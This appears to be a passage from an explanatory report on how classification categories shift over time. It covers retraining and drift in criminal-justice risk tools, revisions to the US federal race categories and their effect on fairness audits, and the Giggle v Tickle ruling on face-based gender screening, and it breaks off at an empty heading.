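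Drift detectors can alert the agency when a score may need checking. Some compare recent features with older ones, for instance by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). These would detect a shift toward younger defendants but not the effect of the text reminders, which leave the files unchanged. Others, such as the Drift Detection Method, track the model's error rate and raise an alarm when it climbs. A simple comparison of predicted and actual rates would also detect the reminders' effect. It could have exposed OXREC's swapped formulas years earlier if the service had made the comparison separately for prisoners and for everyone else.

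Any check for errors has to wait until outcomes are known. A county learns within weeks or months whether someone came to court, but OXREC's main forecast covers two years. In January 2026, the service could have tested that forecast only on people it had scored before January 2024, so the test would have missed most effects of a reform introduced in mid-2025. National statistics take even longer. The newest measurement in the Dutch government's *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (2026) covers 2012 to 2022.

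No one can observe whether a detained defendant would have attended a hearing if released. Suppose judges detain 400 of the 500 defendants with a 30% score. The county learns only whether the other 100 came to court. Judges probably released those 100 for reasons that are not in the file, such as a sister who offered to drive. If 8 of them miss a hearing, a retrained model will give similar defendants an 8% chance of missing one, although the rate might have been 18% if all 500 had been released. The next judge may then release people who have no one to drive them. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, and collecting more records in the same way does not solve it. Comparing strict judges with lenient ones can help if courts assign cases more or less at random.

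Early results guaranteed that retraining would settle only if the model had little influence on the data, but recent theory is more favourable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the range of settings in which common learning algorithms reach stability. Hardt proves that, in the setting he studies, retraining with a sufficient penalty on large predictions converges even if the model's influence is strong. When that influence is the same for everyone, the result is proportional to the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model.

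Two rounds of retraining are enough to measure that influence. In the example where harsh treatment raised reoffending, the forecasts went from 20% to 30% to 35%. The second increase was half the first, so the influence is 0.5. Subtracting half of the first forecast from the second leaves 20%, the rate without any score. An agency that kept its old models could use this calculation to estimate how much reoffending its own scores had caused. But the calculation assumes that nothing else changes between rounds, and if reoffending is measured over two years, two rounds take at least four years.

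### How much old data to keep

An agency that retrains must also decide how far back its data should go. More data usually helps a model, but older records may reflect conditions that have since changed. Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When the Past Misleads*, tested this first on simulated data, with 50 periods of 5,000 cases each. They trained models on progressively longer windows of past data and tested each one on the latest period. When nothing changed over time, extra history helped a little and then stopped helping. A change in the mix of features alone made no real difference. When the relation between features and outcome gradually changed (concept drift in the narrow sense), accuracy held up at first and then fell as the window grew.

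They then used the records of 1,307,789 students who entered 23 community colleges in a southern US state between 2010 and 2021. The task was to predict which of the 2021 entrants would return the following autumn. Older records improved accuracy modestly at some colleges, made little difference at others, and at a third group raised accuracy before lowering it. Across all the colleges together, neither kind of drift had a statistically significant effect. Concept drift was clearly associated with lower accuracy only among the largest third of training sets. The simulation therefore gives strong evidence that old data does harm, but the evidence from the student records is mixed.

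The result on fairness was more consistent. In the simulation, when the relation changed for only one group, adding older data made the model worse for that group and slightly better for the other. In the college data, Yao and colleagues compared four groups defined by sex and minority status. The more the groups differed in how far the relation had changed, the more the model's accuracy differed between them, although no group did worst everywhere. Similarly, if text reminders mainly help people without a stable address, a court tool trained on many years of old records may be less accurate for them than for other defendants.

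Retraining would probably work less well in courts than the study of students suggests. A college finds out within a year whether each student came back, whereas courts wait longer and never observe some outcomes. The study also measured accuracy by AUC, which barely changed in the reminders example even though the forecasts were far too high. A court that followed the study's method should also check calibration.

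### Choosing what to predict

Developers retrain a model on an outcome that somebody has already chosen, such as arrests. If the police stop arresting people for cannabis, a model retrained on arrests will give lower scores in the neighbourhoods where police used to make most of those arrests. The new scores may predict arrests very well, but that accuracy doesn't show whether a cannabis arrest should ever have counted towards someone's risk.

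The Dutch probation service will face this choice when it repairs OXREC. It can retrain the tool on Dutch records, but it must still decide which facts the tool may use and whether judges should see a forecast of any offence or only of violence. The Inspectorate considers neighbourhood and income likely proxies for race or nationality, and says that Dutch law forbids using them unless the service meets strict conditions. The service has said that the neighbourhood score changes a forecast by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average, which suggests it could drop that variable without changing most forecasts much.

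Kentucky could retrain its tool on records that include the Bail Project's clients, which might lower the scores of homeless defendants. It could also predict which defendants will need help getting to court. A homeless man whose risk score gives a judge a reason to detain him might also score high on this second forecast, which would give a clerk a reason to send him a bus ticket.

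## Official race and ethnicity categories and the fairness audits built on them

In a fairness audit, the auditor sorts people by a protected class, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination, and compares how the system treats each group. A court that wants to know whether a tool that predicts reoffending treats racial groups equally therefore needs a racial label for every defendant. A bank testing its lending model, or an employer testing its software for screening job applications, needs the same labels for its applicants. The auditor needs these labels even if the model never receives them.

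The simplest audits compare selection rates. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the system selected and divides it by the highest group's share. As a rule of thumb, American employment guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of possible discrimination. If an employer accepts 50% of one group and 41% of another, the ratio is 0.82 and the employer passes. Other audits compare error rates, such as how often a bank refuses people who would have repaid. Grouping people differently can change the result of either kind of audit.

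### Directive 15

Most racial labels in American data follow Statistical Policy Directive 15, the rules for how federal agencies collect data on race and ethnicity. The directive also covers the civil rights reports that agencies require from companies, so many employers use its categories on their own forms. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House agency, wrote the directive in 1977, largely to help enforce new civil rights laws (OMB, 2024). OMB (2024) describes the categories as "sociopolitical constructs" and says they do not define race biologically or genetically.

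The 1977 version of Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 had four races and a separate ethnic category for people of Hispanic origin. For someone of mixed background, officials were to use the category that "most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). The 1997 version preferred that people report their own race and let them choose more than one. The two versions differ in who decides a person's race and in which races they list.

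Auditors still have to choose between self-reported race and race as recorded by an observer. A manager who rejects applicants with Arabic names acts on the ethnicity he assumes they have, which may differ from the one they would report. Several commenters on the latest revision of OMB's standards said that an observer's record is not necessarily worse than a person's own answer, because it measures something different, including discrimination based on perceived race. OMB nevertheless wants self-reported answers wherever possible.

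In March 2024 OMB revised the directive for the first time since 1997. The new version replaces the separate questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity with a single question that lets people select multiple categories. The old format worked badly for Hispanic respondents. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of them, more than 23 million people, either gave no race or were classified only as "Some Other Race".

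The revision also created a Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) category. Its examples are Lebanese, Iranian, Egyptian, Syrian, Iraqi and Israeli. The 1997 standards counted people with these origins as White. OMB considered a separate category that year but found no public agreement on whether to define it by language, geography or something else.

The boundary of the Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) category is still in dispute. Many commenters wanted the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese. OMB decided against listing them because of a 2015 Census Bureau test on 1.2 million housing units that compared forms with and without a MENA box. When the box was available, 79.0% of Armenian respondents chose White and 12.6% chose MENA. No Somali respondents chose MENA, and 8.0% of Sudanese respondents did. Requests continued after the decision,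 and the Census Bureau's *SPD 15 Race and Ethnicity Implementation Plan* records 108 comments about adding Armenians to the category.

The test is good evidence of how people answer a form but weaker evidence of who suffers discrimination as a Middle Easterner. An Armenian who ticks White may still have a name that an employer takes for Iranian.

### One set of decisions, two audits

Suppose an employer's software selects 500 of 1,000 White applicants and 82 of 200 Black applicants under the old categories. The employer then sorts the same people by the new categories, and 100 of the White applicants are now counted as Middle Eastern or North African. The software had selected 30 of those 100.

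| Categories | Group | Applicants | Selected | Rate | Ratio to highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | White | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Old | Black | 200 | 82 | 41% | 0.82 |
| New | White | 900 | 470 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| New | Middle Eastern or North African | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.57 |
| New | Black | 200 | 82 | 41% | 0.79 |

The employer passes under the old categories, but under the new ones the MENA applicants' ratio is 30 ÷ 52.2, or 0.57, far below four-fifths. The software's decisions are the same in both cases. The disparity did not show in the old White rate of 50% because that rate averaged 52.2% for nine-tenths of the group with 30% for the MENA tenth. If the software had rejected all 100 MENA applicants, the old White rate would still have been 47%.

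The Black applicants' ratio also falls below 0.8, from 0.82 to 0.79. Nobody redefined their category and the software selected the same 82 people, but the comparison group lost its least successful members, so its selection rate rose. An employer who tracked only the Black ratio from year to year might conclude that the software had got worse.

Auditors also have to choose how to count people who tick several boxes. Suppose 40 of the 100 MENA applicants also ticked White, and the software selected 20 of those 40 but only 10 of the other 60. OMB lets agencies count such people in both groups, which gives a MENA ratio of 0.58. Agencies can also put them in a separate multiracial group, as long as they publish another breakdown alongside it. The people who ticked only MENA then have a selection rate of 16.7% and a ratio of 0.32. The first method hides the low selection rate of people who tick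 only MENA, while the second can leave groups too small to analyse.

### How researchers choose the groups

In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (2023), Amina Abdu, Irene Pasquetto and Abigail Jacobs examined 60 papers published between 2018 and 2020 at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing. Researchers used inconsistent notions of race, sometimes within a single analysis. Their categories often resembled those in law, but the habits of academic computer science influenced them just as much. Few papers explained how the researchers had chosen their categories, and even fewer justified the choice.

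This makes older results hard to reuse. If a paper reports that a model is fair to "White" and "non-White" people without saying which group included Egyptians, a reader cannot tell whether the finding would hold under the 2024 revision.

In *Racial Categories in Machine Learning* (2019), Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes argued that racial categories in the United States are themselves part of a system that gives people unequal status. If designers ignore the categories, they stop measuring that inequality, but building the categories into software helps to keep them in place. Benthall and Haynes suggested using software to find patterns of segregation in the data, such as who lives near whom, and then aiming for fairness between the groups it finds.

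Clustering software could help when official categories are slow to change. If Lebanese families in a city live mostly in two neighbourhoods and a lender refuses them more often, the software might find them even if no form has a Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) box. But it would probably miss a group whose members live scattered across the city. The groups could also change with each analysis, making it harder to compare one year with the next. And a rejected applicant would struggle to bring a claim as a member of a cluster, since discrimination law protects race and national origin. The method is more useful for finding disparities that an ordinary audit misses than for replacing that audit.

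### Joining old and new labels

An employer that adopts the new categories still has years of files under the old ones. Statisticians use the term "bridging" for combining data collected under different versions of a classification.

The easiest bridge converts new labels back into old ones by counting everyone who ticks MENA as White. This keeps a long series going but loses the new category. It would also count some people as White who used to count as Black. In the 2015 test, 98.4% of Sudanese respondents chose Black when the form had no MENA box, against 87.2% when it did. The bridge also can't assign an old race category to anyone who ticks only "Hispanic or Latino", which is now a complete answer, because the new form doesn't show which race that person would have chosen on the old one.

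Bridging in the other direction requires a sample of people who have answered both versions. The Census Bureau planned such a comparison in the Current Population Survey from November 2025, according to The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on the Current Population Survey and SPD15* (2025). If one in ten people in a sample who tick White on the old form tick MENA on the new one, an analyst can treat each old White record as nine-tenths White and one-tenth MENA.

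This gets the size of the hypothetical group right, since a tenth of 1,000 is 100. But it also assigns the group a tenth of the 500 successful applicants, or 50 people, so the estimated selection rate is 50% for both groups and the disparity disappears. Giving every record the same weight will always produce this result, because the weights contain no information about which applicants were Middle Eastern. This kind of bridging can be used to estimate how many people belong to a group, but not how an employer treated them.

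The employer could instead ask the applicants again, but those it rejected have less reason to reply. If everyone it selected replies but only half of the rest do, the responses will come from 65 MENA applicants, 30 of whom were selected, and 685 White applicants, 470 of whom were selected. The ratio of MENA to White selection rates rises from 0.57 to 0.67, which makes the software look fairer than it was.

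### Finding the labels a new definition invalidates

The employer doesn't need to ask everyone. Lamaakal's method for repairing labels after a rule change, published in August 2026, could help narrow down whom to ask. It represents the old and new definitions as simple conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not", lists the conditions that changed, and checks whether any of them could alter the label on each stored record.

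A label often stays the same when one condition changes because another condition hasn't. If the rule is "A or B" and only B changes, anyone who meets condition A keeps the same label. Lamaakal proves that a label remains correct if unchanged conditions block every path from a changed condition to the final answer. The software leaves those records alone and re-evaluates all the others, including uncertain cases.

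The old definition of White was roughly "origins in Europe, the Middle East or North Africa", and the new one drops the last two regions. An applicant whose file says "Irish" is still White, and the software can relabel one whose file says only "Lebanese". Records that say just "White" go to human annotators. To limit their work, the method picks the records whose new labels are hardest to infer and those that best represent the rest. Developers then update the model on the corrected records, along with a sample of unchanged ones so that it keeps what it had learned correctly.

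Lamaakal tested this on financial, demographic, cybersecurity and graph data. It saved time and retained 94.6% of the affected records for reprocessing. That is a good result, but an auditor would want to know whose records were in the missing 5.4%, because a new category may be small, and losing even a few dozen of its members could change its selection rate.

Many employers stored only the ticked box, so all 1,000 White applicants in the example would go to the annotators. The applicant whose file says "Lebanese" is also harder to classify than the software allows for, because the directive defines categories by origin but also asks people to choose for themselves, and some people with Lebanese grandparents will keep ticking White.

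### The multiracial boom of 2020

The Census Bureau's experience shows that using software to turn people's origins into races can change population counts. The number of Americans counted under two or more races rose from 9 million (2.9% of the population) in 2010 to 33.8 million (10.2%) in 2020, according to Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*. Newspapers described the increase as a multiracial boom.

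Paul Starr and Christina Pao argued in *The Multiracial Complication* (2024) that the multiracial boom in the 2020 census was mostly a statistical illusion. The census form invited people to write in their origins as well as tick a race. If someone ticked one race but wrote an origin that the Census Bureau's algorithm assigned to a different one, the algorithm recorded that person as multiracial. Starr and Pao objected that where a person's ancestors came from is separate from the race that person identifies with.

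The Bureau agrees that changes in design, coding and processing account for a substantial share of the increase, but it calls them improvements and says the population also changed. So the main disagreement is about which count is correct. People who see race as identity will say the algorithm overrode respondents' answers, while those who see it as origin will say the algorithm completed them.

An auditor has to deal with the effect whichever view is right. Suppose 29 of every 1,000 applicants to a lender are multiracial, and the lender approves 40% of them. New coding then reclassifies another 73 of every 1,000 applicants from White to multiracial, and the lender approves 60% of those. The multiracial approval rate rises to 54%, and the lender appears to have become much fairer without changing its lending. The League of Women Voters has urged the Bureau to say clearly when new coding,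 rather than a change in the population, is likely to explain such a shift.

### Guessing race from surnames and addresses

Many organisations have no racial labels at all. American lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants for a car loan about their race. Auditors then estimate it, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method that Marc Elliott and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published in 2009. It combines a census table of surnames with census data on neighbourhoods:

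P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

Here r is a racial category, s a surname and g a neighbourhood. The first factor is the share of people with that surname who belong to the category. The second is the share of people in that category who live in that neighbourhood. Suppose 80% of people with the applicant's surname are White and 20% are Black, and one in every 100,000 White Americans and four in every 100,000 Black Americans live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The products 0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 4 are equal, so the method gives the applicant a 50% probability of being White and a 50% probability of being Black.

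The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. This is doubtful for recent immigrants, who often settle near others from the same country.

The method cannot assign people to a new category because both factors come from tables that use the old categories. The published surname tables have no MENA column, so someone with a common Lebanese surname will usually come out as White. Changing the formula would not help, because the numbers it needs don't exist. The Bureau could build a rough table from the origins people wrote on the 2020 form, but that would repeat the step that Starr and Pao criticised. A sample survey would contain too few people with most surnames.

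Even a good name list would distort the measured disparity. Suppose a list flags 60 of the employer's 100 MENA applicants and wrongly flags 20 White ones, and that within each group the software selects flagged and unflagged applicants at about the same rate. The flagged group then has 28 successful applicants out of 80, or 35%, and everyone else has 472 out of 920, or 51%. The ratio is 0.68, compared with the true 0.57, so the software looks fairer than it is. But if the software treats people with recognisably Arabic names worst, a list that finds only those people will exaggerate the disparity for MENA applicants as a whole.

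### The stalled revision

Since 28 March 2024, agencies have had to use the new categories in any new data collection, but older forms can keep the 1997 categories for several more years. Someone with Syrian parents might therefore be MENA on one federal form and White on another in the same week, and each label would be correct under its form's rules.

Agencies originally had until September 2025 to submit plans for the change. The Office of Management and Budget first moved this deadline to March 2026 and has since extended it to 28 March 2027. Sources disagree on the deadline for converting every existing form. The Congressional Research Service gives 28 March 2029, the date in the directive itself, but *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*, a consultancy's blog post by Cox, gives 28 September 2029.

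The Census Bureau had planned to adopt the new question early. Its *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024) committed it to using the question in the 2027 edition of that survey, which collects detailed data on American households every year. The Bureau repeated the plan in December 2025, according to The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on Puerto Rico Community Survey and ACS Revisions* (2025). On 11 May 2026 it said the survey would use the 1997 standards instead, as Talking Points Memo reported in *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026).

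A reply to Anderson's forum post *The latest FRN on the ACS and PRCS* quotes the Bureau citing OMB's latest extension as its reason. This is not very convincing, because the extension gave agencies more time to submit a plan and the Bureau already had one. In April, after OMB announced the extension, the Bureau had also pointed Talking Points Memo to its 2024 commitment. Meghan Maury-Fox, who served on the committee behind the new standards, told the site that the only possible explanation was the administration's policy priorities. That is plausible, but no published document shows who made the decision or why.

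In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census altogether. Every census since 1790 has included race in some form. The Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) states that the count should be "colorblind" and that race is "immaterial" to dividing seats in Congress among the states. The Bureau also expects that more people would answer a shorter form.

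Other surveys would still ask about race, and the Bureau could take race data from government records. But Contreras points out that the Bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed counts without asking people, or whether records would replace their answers. Civil rights groups fear that officials would end up deciding people's race for them. An outside analysis of 52,424 public comments found that 86% opposed the proposal as a whole, though commenters are not a representative sample of the public.

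The comment period closed on 2 November 2026. The administration is due to send Congress its list of census topics by 1 April 2027, and a new president could reverse the plan in 2029, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

Employers may also soon collect less data on their workers' race and sex. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, has required many employers to report this data since 1966. It has now proposed to end this requirement, according to Morgan Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026).

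### Periodic re-specification

Periodic re-specification is the idea that a body with authority over a category should revise its definition at regular intervals, and that data and models should then be updated to match. Directive 15 is a good test case because its revision was about as well supported as such a revision could be. Career staff from some 35 agencies wrote the recommendations. They had the results of the 2015 test, which included about 75,000 follow-up interviews, and they received more than 20,000 public comments.

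Testing improved the result by revealing a problem that debate about what race is would not have uncovered. The staff had recommended telling respondents, "Note, you may report more than one group." A later test found that this sentence caused considerably fewer people to report more than one, so OMB left it out.

Evidence was less useful for settling disagreements about a category's purpose. Many commenters wanted OMB to identify descendants of people enslaved in the United States, citing research showing that this group differs in income and wealth. Some civil rights groups objected that the label would be hard to verify and might disrupt the count of Black Americans. OMB deferred the question for further research, which could show how people would answer it but not whether the government ought to make this distinction.

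The revisions have also been slow. Twenty years passed between the first version and the second, and 27 between the second and the third. An earlier working group studied a combined question and a MENA category from 2014 to 2018, and OMB asked for comments on the group's proposals in 2017, but no revision followed until 2024. OMB has now promised a review every ten years, though a review may end with a recommendation to change nothing. A model retrained every month could go through 120 versions between reviews, all using the same racial categories.

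More frequent revisions would make it harder to tell whether discrimination is getting better or worse, because each revision interrupts the series that auditors use to track it. OMB kept nearly all the existing category names partly for this reason. An organisation can reduce this problem by auditing its system under both schemes for a few years. In the invented example, the employer would then see that the Black ratio fell from 0.82 to 0.79 on the day it changed categories, and would not blame the software.

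Politics is the more serious obstacle. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, Russell Vought, argues that the directive's system for classifying citizens by race is the foundation of state-sanctioned racism, and that finer categories generate more grievances. Supporters of the directive answer that nobody can detect discrimination against a group that the data leave out. The think tank objects to the government sorting people by race at all, so a review designed to choose the best categories cannot resolve the dispute, even if both sides accept every result of the 2015 test.

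Delay can also do lasting damage. The League of Women Voters calculated that if the American Community Survey first used the new question in 2028, results would arrive in September 2029, too late to correct any problems before the 2030 census, and the next census is not until 2040.

An employer or a bank can already ask for detailed origins on a voluntary form, as the 2024 standards do, and store each answer with the exact wording of the question. It can then count a person who ticks both "White" and "Lebanese" under either the older standards or the 2024 ones, much as hospitals could recalculate old kidney scores from stored blood results. But it should not publish or test results for every small group separately. Rates for small groups are imprecise, and publishing them risks identifying individuals. An auditor who compares 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level should also expect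 about one false alarm, even if the software treats them all alike.

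## The legal meaning of woman and an app that screened faces

The category "woman" has no single source where an auditor can look up the rule, unlike federal racial categories in the United States, which one office sets. Courts and governments in Australia, Britain and the United States have recently given "woman" conflicting legal meanings, and one country may use two of them at once for different purposes. An Australian company ran into this problem when it used photographs to decide who could join a women-only app.

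### How Giggle admitted and then removed a user

In February 2021 Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman, joined Giggle, an app that its founder, Sall Grover, marketed as a safe online space for women. Registration required a selfie, which another company's software examined to tell men's faces from women's. Giggle had set the software below its maximum reliability so that it would err towards letting people in, and the software accepted Tickle.

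According to the appeal judgment, *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (Perry, Abraham and Kennett, 2026), Tickle found in September or early October that she could no longer post or comment. Grover had most likely blocked her while reviewing photographs that the software had already accepted. Grover could not remember doing so, but said that she would have relied on the selfie alone and was reviewing large numbers of them quickly. A substantial number of other users lost access in the same way. Tickle sent eight emails about it but did not regain access.

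Grover's review added no evidence because she looked at the same photograph as the software. She applied a stricter standard, which had much the same effect as raising the cut-off. According to the officers who described Lavender, their 20-second checks had a similar weakness, because a reviewer who has little more information than the software can only accept its guess or make a different one.

Tickle sued under Australia's Sex Discrimination Act, which has covered gender identity since 2013. The Act distinguishes direct discrimination, treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, imposing a condition that disadvantages people with that characteristic. At trial, Bromwich (2024), in *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)*, found indirect discrimination because users had to look like cisgender women (women recorded as female at birth), which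 disadvantaged transgender women. He rejected the direct claim because nobody had proved that Grover knew Tickle was transgender when blocking her. He awarded Tickle A$10,000.

On 15 May 2026, three appeal judges of the Full Federal Court found instead that removing Tickle and refusing to readmit her were two acts of direct discrimination. They raised the damages to A$20,000, partly because of Grover's later conduct, according to the Federal Court of Australia's summary, *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026).

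### Judging someone by appearance

Grover argued that she had excluded everyone who looked male, whatever their gender identity. On this view, she treated Tickle as she would have treated any man, and any discrimination was on the ground of sex.

The Act's definition of gender identity made this hard to maintain. It covers a person's "gender-related identity, appearance or mannerisms", and the Act also forbids treating people worse because of characteristics that others generally attribute to those who share their gender identity. Abraham and Kennett found that Grover had removed Tickle because of what they called, "for want of a better expression, male facial features". They saw no evidence that Grover cared about users' appearance for its own sake. She used it as a "decision-making tool" to keep out people who were not women by her definition.

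Justice Perry, writing separately, explained why Tickle did not have to prove that Grover knew Tickle was transgender. Perry reasoned that people usually judge gender from impressions, and that a transgender person should not have to disclose her history to have legal protection. A knowledge requirement would also let someone escape liability by denying, as Grover does, that transgender women are a distinct group.

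This reasoning matters for software because a classifier has no information about anyone's gender identity. If an Australian court applied the same approach, a company that let a model reject faces automatically could not use that lack of information as a defence. The court has not yet had to decide such a case, because Giggle's software admitted Tickle and a person removed her.

Grover also argued that the app was a "special measure" to achieve equality between men and women, which the Act permits. The judges held that such a measure is a defence only against a claim of sex discrimination. They reasoned that otherwise a women-only swimming class could lawfully turn away lesbians. They accepted that Grover's reading was the more natural one if the provision stood alone, but thought the rest of the Act supported theirs. Law and Religion Australia's blog post *Routine name check of transgender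 person unlawful* (2026) argues that Parliament meant the defence to cover every kind of discrimination and that the ruling leaves women generally unable to keep spaces for those born female.

### The word "woman" after 2013

The judges had to compare Tickle's treatment with someone else's. Grover proposed a cisgender man, whom she would also have blocked, while Tickle proposed a cisgender woman, whom Grover would have admitted. Abraham and Kennett thought the second comparison worked only if Tickle was a woman. If she was a man, Grover might have removed her because of her sex.

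Until 2013 the Act defined a woman as "a member of the female sex irrespective of age". Parliament then repealed the definition, added gender identity and intersex status as protected characteristics, and replaced "opposite sex" with "different sex". According to the official memorandum, the definition was repealed so that "woman" would not be read so narrowly that a transgender woman lost protection under other parts of the Act. Abraham and Kennett concluded that the Act no longer relies on a fixed, binary idea of sex.

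They then looked at ordinary usage. In 1993 an earlier Full Court had held that a transgender woman could not receive a wife's pension because she had not had surgery, but it said that "female" in ordinary English would include someone who had. Abraham and Kennett thought that this usage had become more common since. Tickle had undergone surgery, so she was a woman in the ordinary sense of the word. They suggested that usage might now also include transgender women who have not had surgery, but did not decide the point, so the correct label for those women under the Act remains unsettled.

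The judges disagreed with Bromwich about her Queensland birth certificate, which recorded her as female. He seems to have treated it as decisive. Abraham and Kennett held that a state document could not by itself control the meaning of a federal Act. But they accepted that every state and territory lets people change their registered sex, and that this was evidence of how Australians now use the word.

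The fullest reasoning on what "woman" means comes from two of the three judges, who found that sex is not necessarily fixed. The third, Perry, said that the amendments "strongly suggest" this but found it unnecessary to decide. Equality Australia, an LGBTIQ+ rights organisation that intervened in the appeal, nevertheless attributes the finding to the whole court.

On 10 September 2026, the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear an appeal. Law and Religion Australia quotes its brief reasons, which deal only with the special-measures defence, and points out that such a refusal sets no precedent. The High Court could therefore still consider the meaning of "sex" in another case, or Parliament could act first. Two senior opposition politicians have suggested adding a definition of biological sex to the Act if they win the next election, according to the Victorian Government Solicitor's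 Office's *Full Federal Court hands down landmark decision on gender identity discrimination* (2026).

### Britain and the United States

In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court reached nearly the opposite result in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers*. The dispute began with a Scottish law that aimed for women to hold half the seats on public boards. The Scottish government counted transgender women toward that half if they had a gender recognition certificate, a document that changes a person's legal sex. The campaign group For Women Scotland argued that the Equality Act 2010 did not allow this.

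The Scottish government relied on the Gender Recognition Act 2004, under which a gender recognition certificate changes a person's sex "for all purposes" unless another law provides otherwise. The government argued that Parliament knew of that rule in 2010 and wrote no exception into the Equality Act. For Women Scotland answered that women need protection as a sex, and that the Equality Act makes sense only if "sex" means biology.

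The court unanimously agreed with the campaigners. It reasoned that if a certificate counted, a pregnant transgender man who held one would be legally male and would not be covered by the Act's protections for pregnant women. Women's services would also have to treat transgender women differently depending on whether they held a certificate, a confidential document that staff often could not ask to see. The judges stressed that transgender people are still protected under the Act through the separate characteristic of gender reassignment.

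Much of the difference between the two countries comes from their statutes. Britain's Equality Act still defines a woman as "a female of any age", which is close to the wording Australia repealed. Both courts said they were interpreting legislation and had no authority to settle the wider argument about sex and gender.

In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14168, signed on 20 January 2025, defines sex as an "immutable biological classification as either male or female". It defines a female as someone who belongs, at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell. The order argues that letting men who identify as women into women's shelters and changing rooms deprives women of safety and dignity. Opponents reply that it makes transgender people carry documents that expose them to harassment, and that it has no clear place for some people with intersex conditions.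 They also point out that an embryo has no reproductive organs at conception. The order binds federal agencies but does not change state law.

Grover shares the view behind the order. The Catholic Herald's *High court rejects Sall Grover’s appeal in transgender discrimination case* reports that she argued in court that sex is "binary and immutable", and said after the High Court's decision that women "require legal protections" they now lack. Equality Australia says the ruling lets transgender Australians take part in public life safely and with dignity. Both sides appeal partly to protection from harm, but they want the legal category to protect different groups.

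### One person, several correct labels

Suppose officials recorded a woman named Anna as male at birth, and she has since had surgery and obtained every document the law allows. Whether the law classes her as a woman depends on where she was born, where she lives, why someone is asking, and when.

| Place and date | Purpose | Legal label |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, May 2026 | Sex Discrimination Act | Woman |
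| Scotland, 2024 | Equality Act, as the Scottish appeal court read it | Woman |
| Scotland, May 2025 | Equality Act, after the Supreme Court's ruling | Man |
| Scotland, May 2025 | Birth certificate | Female |
| United States, December 2024 | New passport | Female |
| United States, December 2025 | New passport | Male |
| California, December 2025 | State birth certificate | Female |

American passport applicants could choose their own sex marker in 2024. The State Department ended that choice under the executive order, and in November 2025 the US Supreme Court let the department enforce the new rule while a lawsuit continued.

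A model given only Anna's photograph must give the same answer in all seven rows, so it will be wrong in at least two. More training photographs will not help, because the rows do not differ in anything a camera can record. If the model also had the country, purpose and date, it could look up the right rule. It would then need facts such as her birth record, surgery or certificate to apply that rule, and a service that has those facts has little reason to analyse her face.

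The two Scottish rows for the Equality Act differ because of a Supreme Court ruling in 2025. In principle, the ruling declared what the Act had meant since 2010 and did not amend it. The 2024 label was therefore wrong in hindsight, even though it followed the ruling then in force. An organisation that stores such labels needs to record which interpretation it applied, as well as which statute.

### What a face classifier measures

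Software that sorts faces by gender usually learns from photographs that annotators have labelled "male" or "female", often judging by the face, the name or both. It learns which features, such as jaw shape, hair or make-up, go with each label, so at best it predicts how an observer would label the person in the picture.

None of the legal definitions uses appearance to decide who is a woman. The British and American rules are based on biology, a gender recognition certificate depends on an application to a panel, and Abraham and Kennett relied on surgery and the ordinary use of a word. Tickle's face was the same before and after Queensland reissued her birth certificate. Appearance matters in Australian law because a business must not treat a person worse for it.

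The best-known accuracy tests date from 2018 and 2019 and measured the systems of that time. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial systems on 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians. The worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no system misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. *How Computers See Gender* (2019), by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker, tested commercial services on Instagram photographs whose owners had labelled their own gender. The services were right about 98% of the time for cisgender women, 87% for transgender women and 70% for transgender men. They were always wrong about people who were neither men nor women, because their only labels were male and female.

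Those percentages should not be applied to software on sale in 2026, since newer image models may well do better on the same photographs. But a better score would mean closer agreement with the test's labels, and someone would still have chosen what those labels meant.

A high overall accuracy score can reveal little, as an invented example shows. A women-only app receives selfies from 9,700 cisgender women, 100 transgender women and 200 men. Its filter accepts 98% of the cisgender women, 60 of the transgender women and 10 of the men. The filter is correct for 97.6% of applicants if transgender women count as women, and for 97.4% if they count as men. The two definitions disagree about every transgender woman, but the score barely changes because transgender women are only 1% of applicants.

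The same filter turns away 194 cisgender women and 190 men. When nearly all applicants are women, even a small error rate excludes a lot of them, and those with more masculine features will probably be excluded most often. This may be why Giggle made its filter lenient. But a lenient filter lets in more men, and Giggle then relied on quick human judgements to remove them.

### The case for not inferring gender

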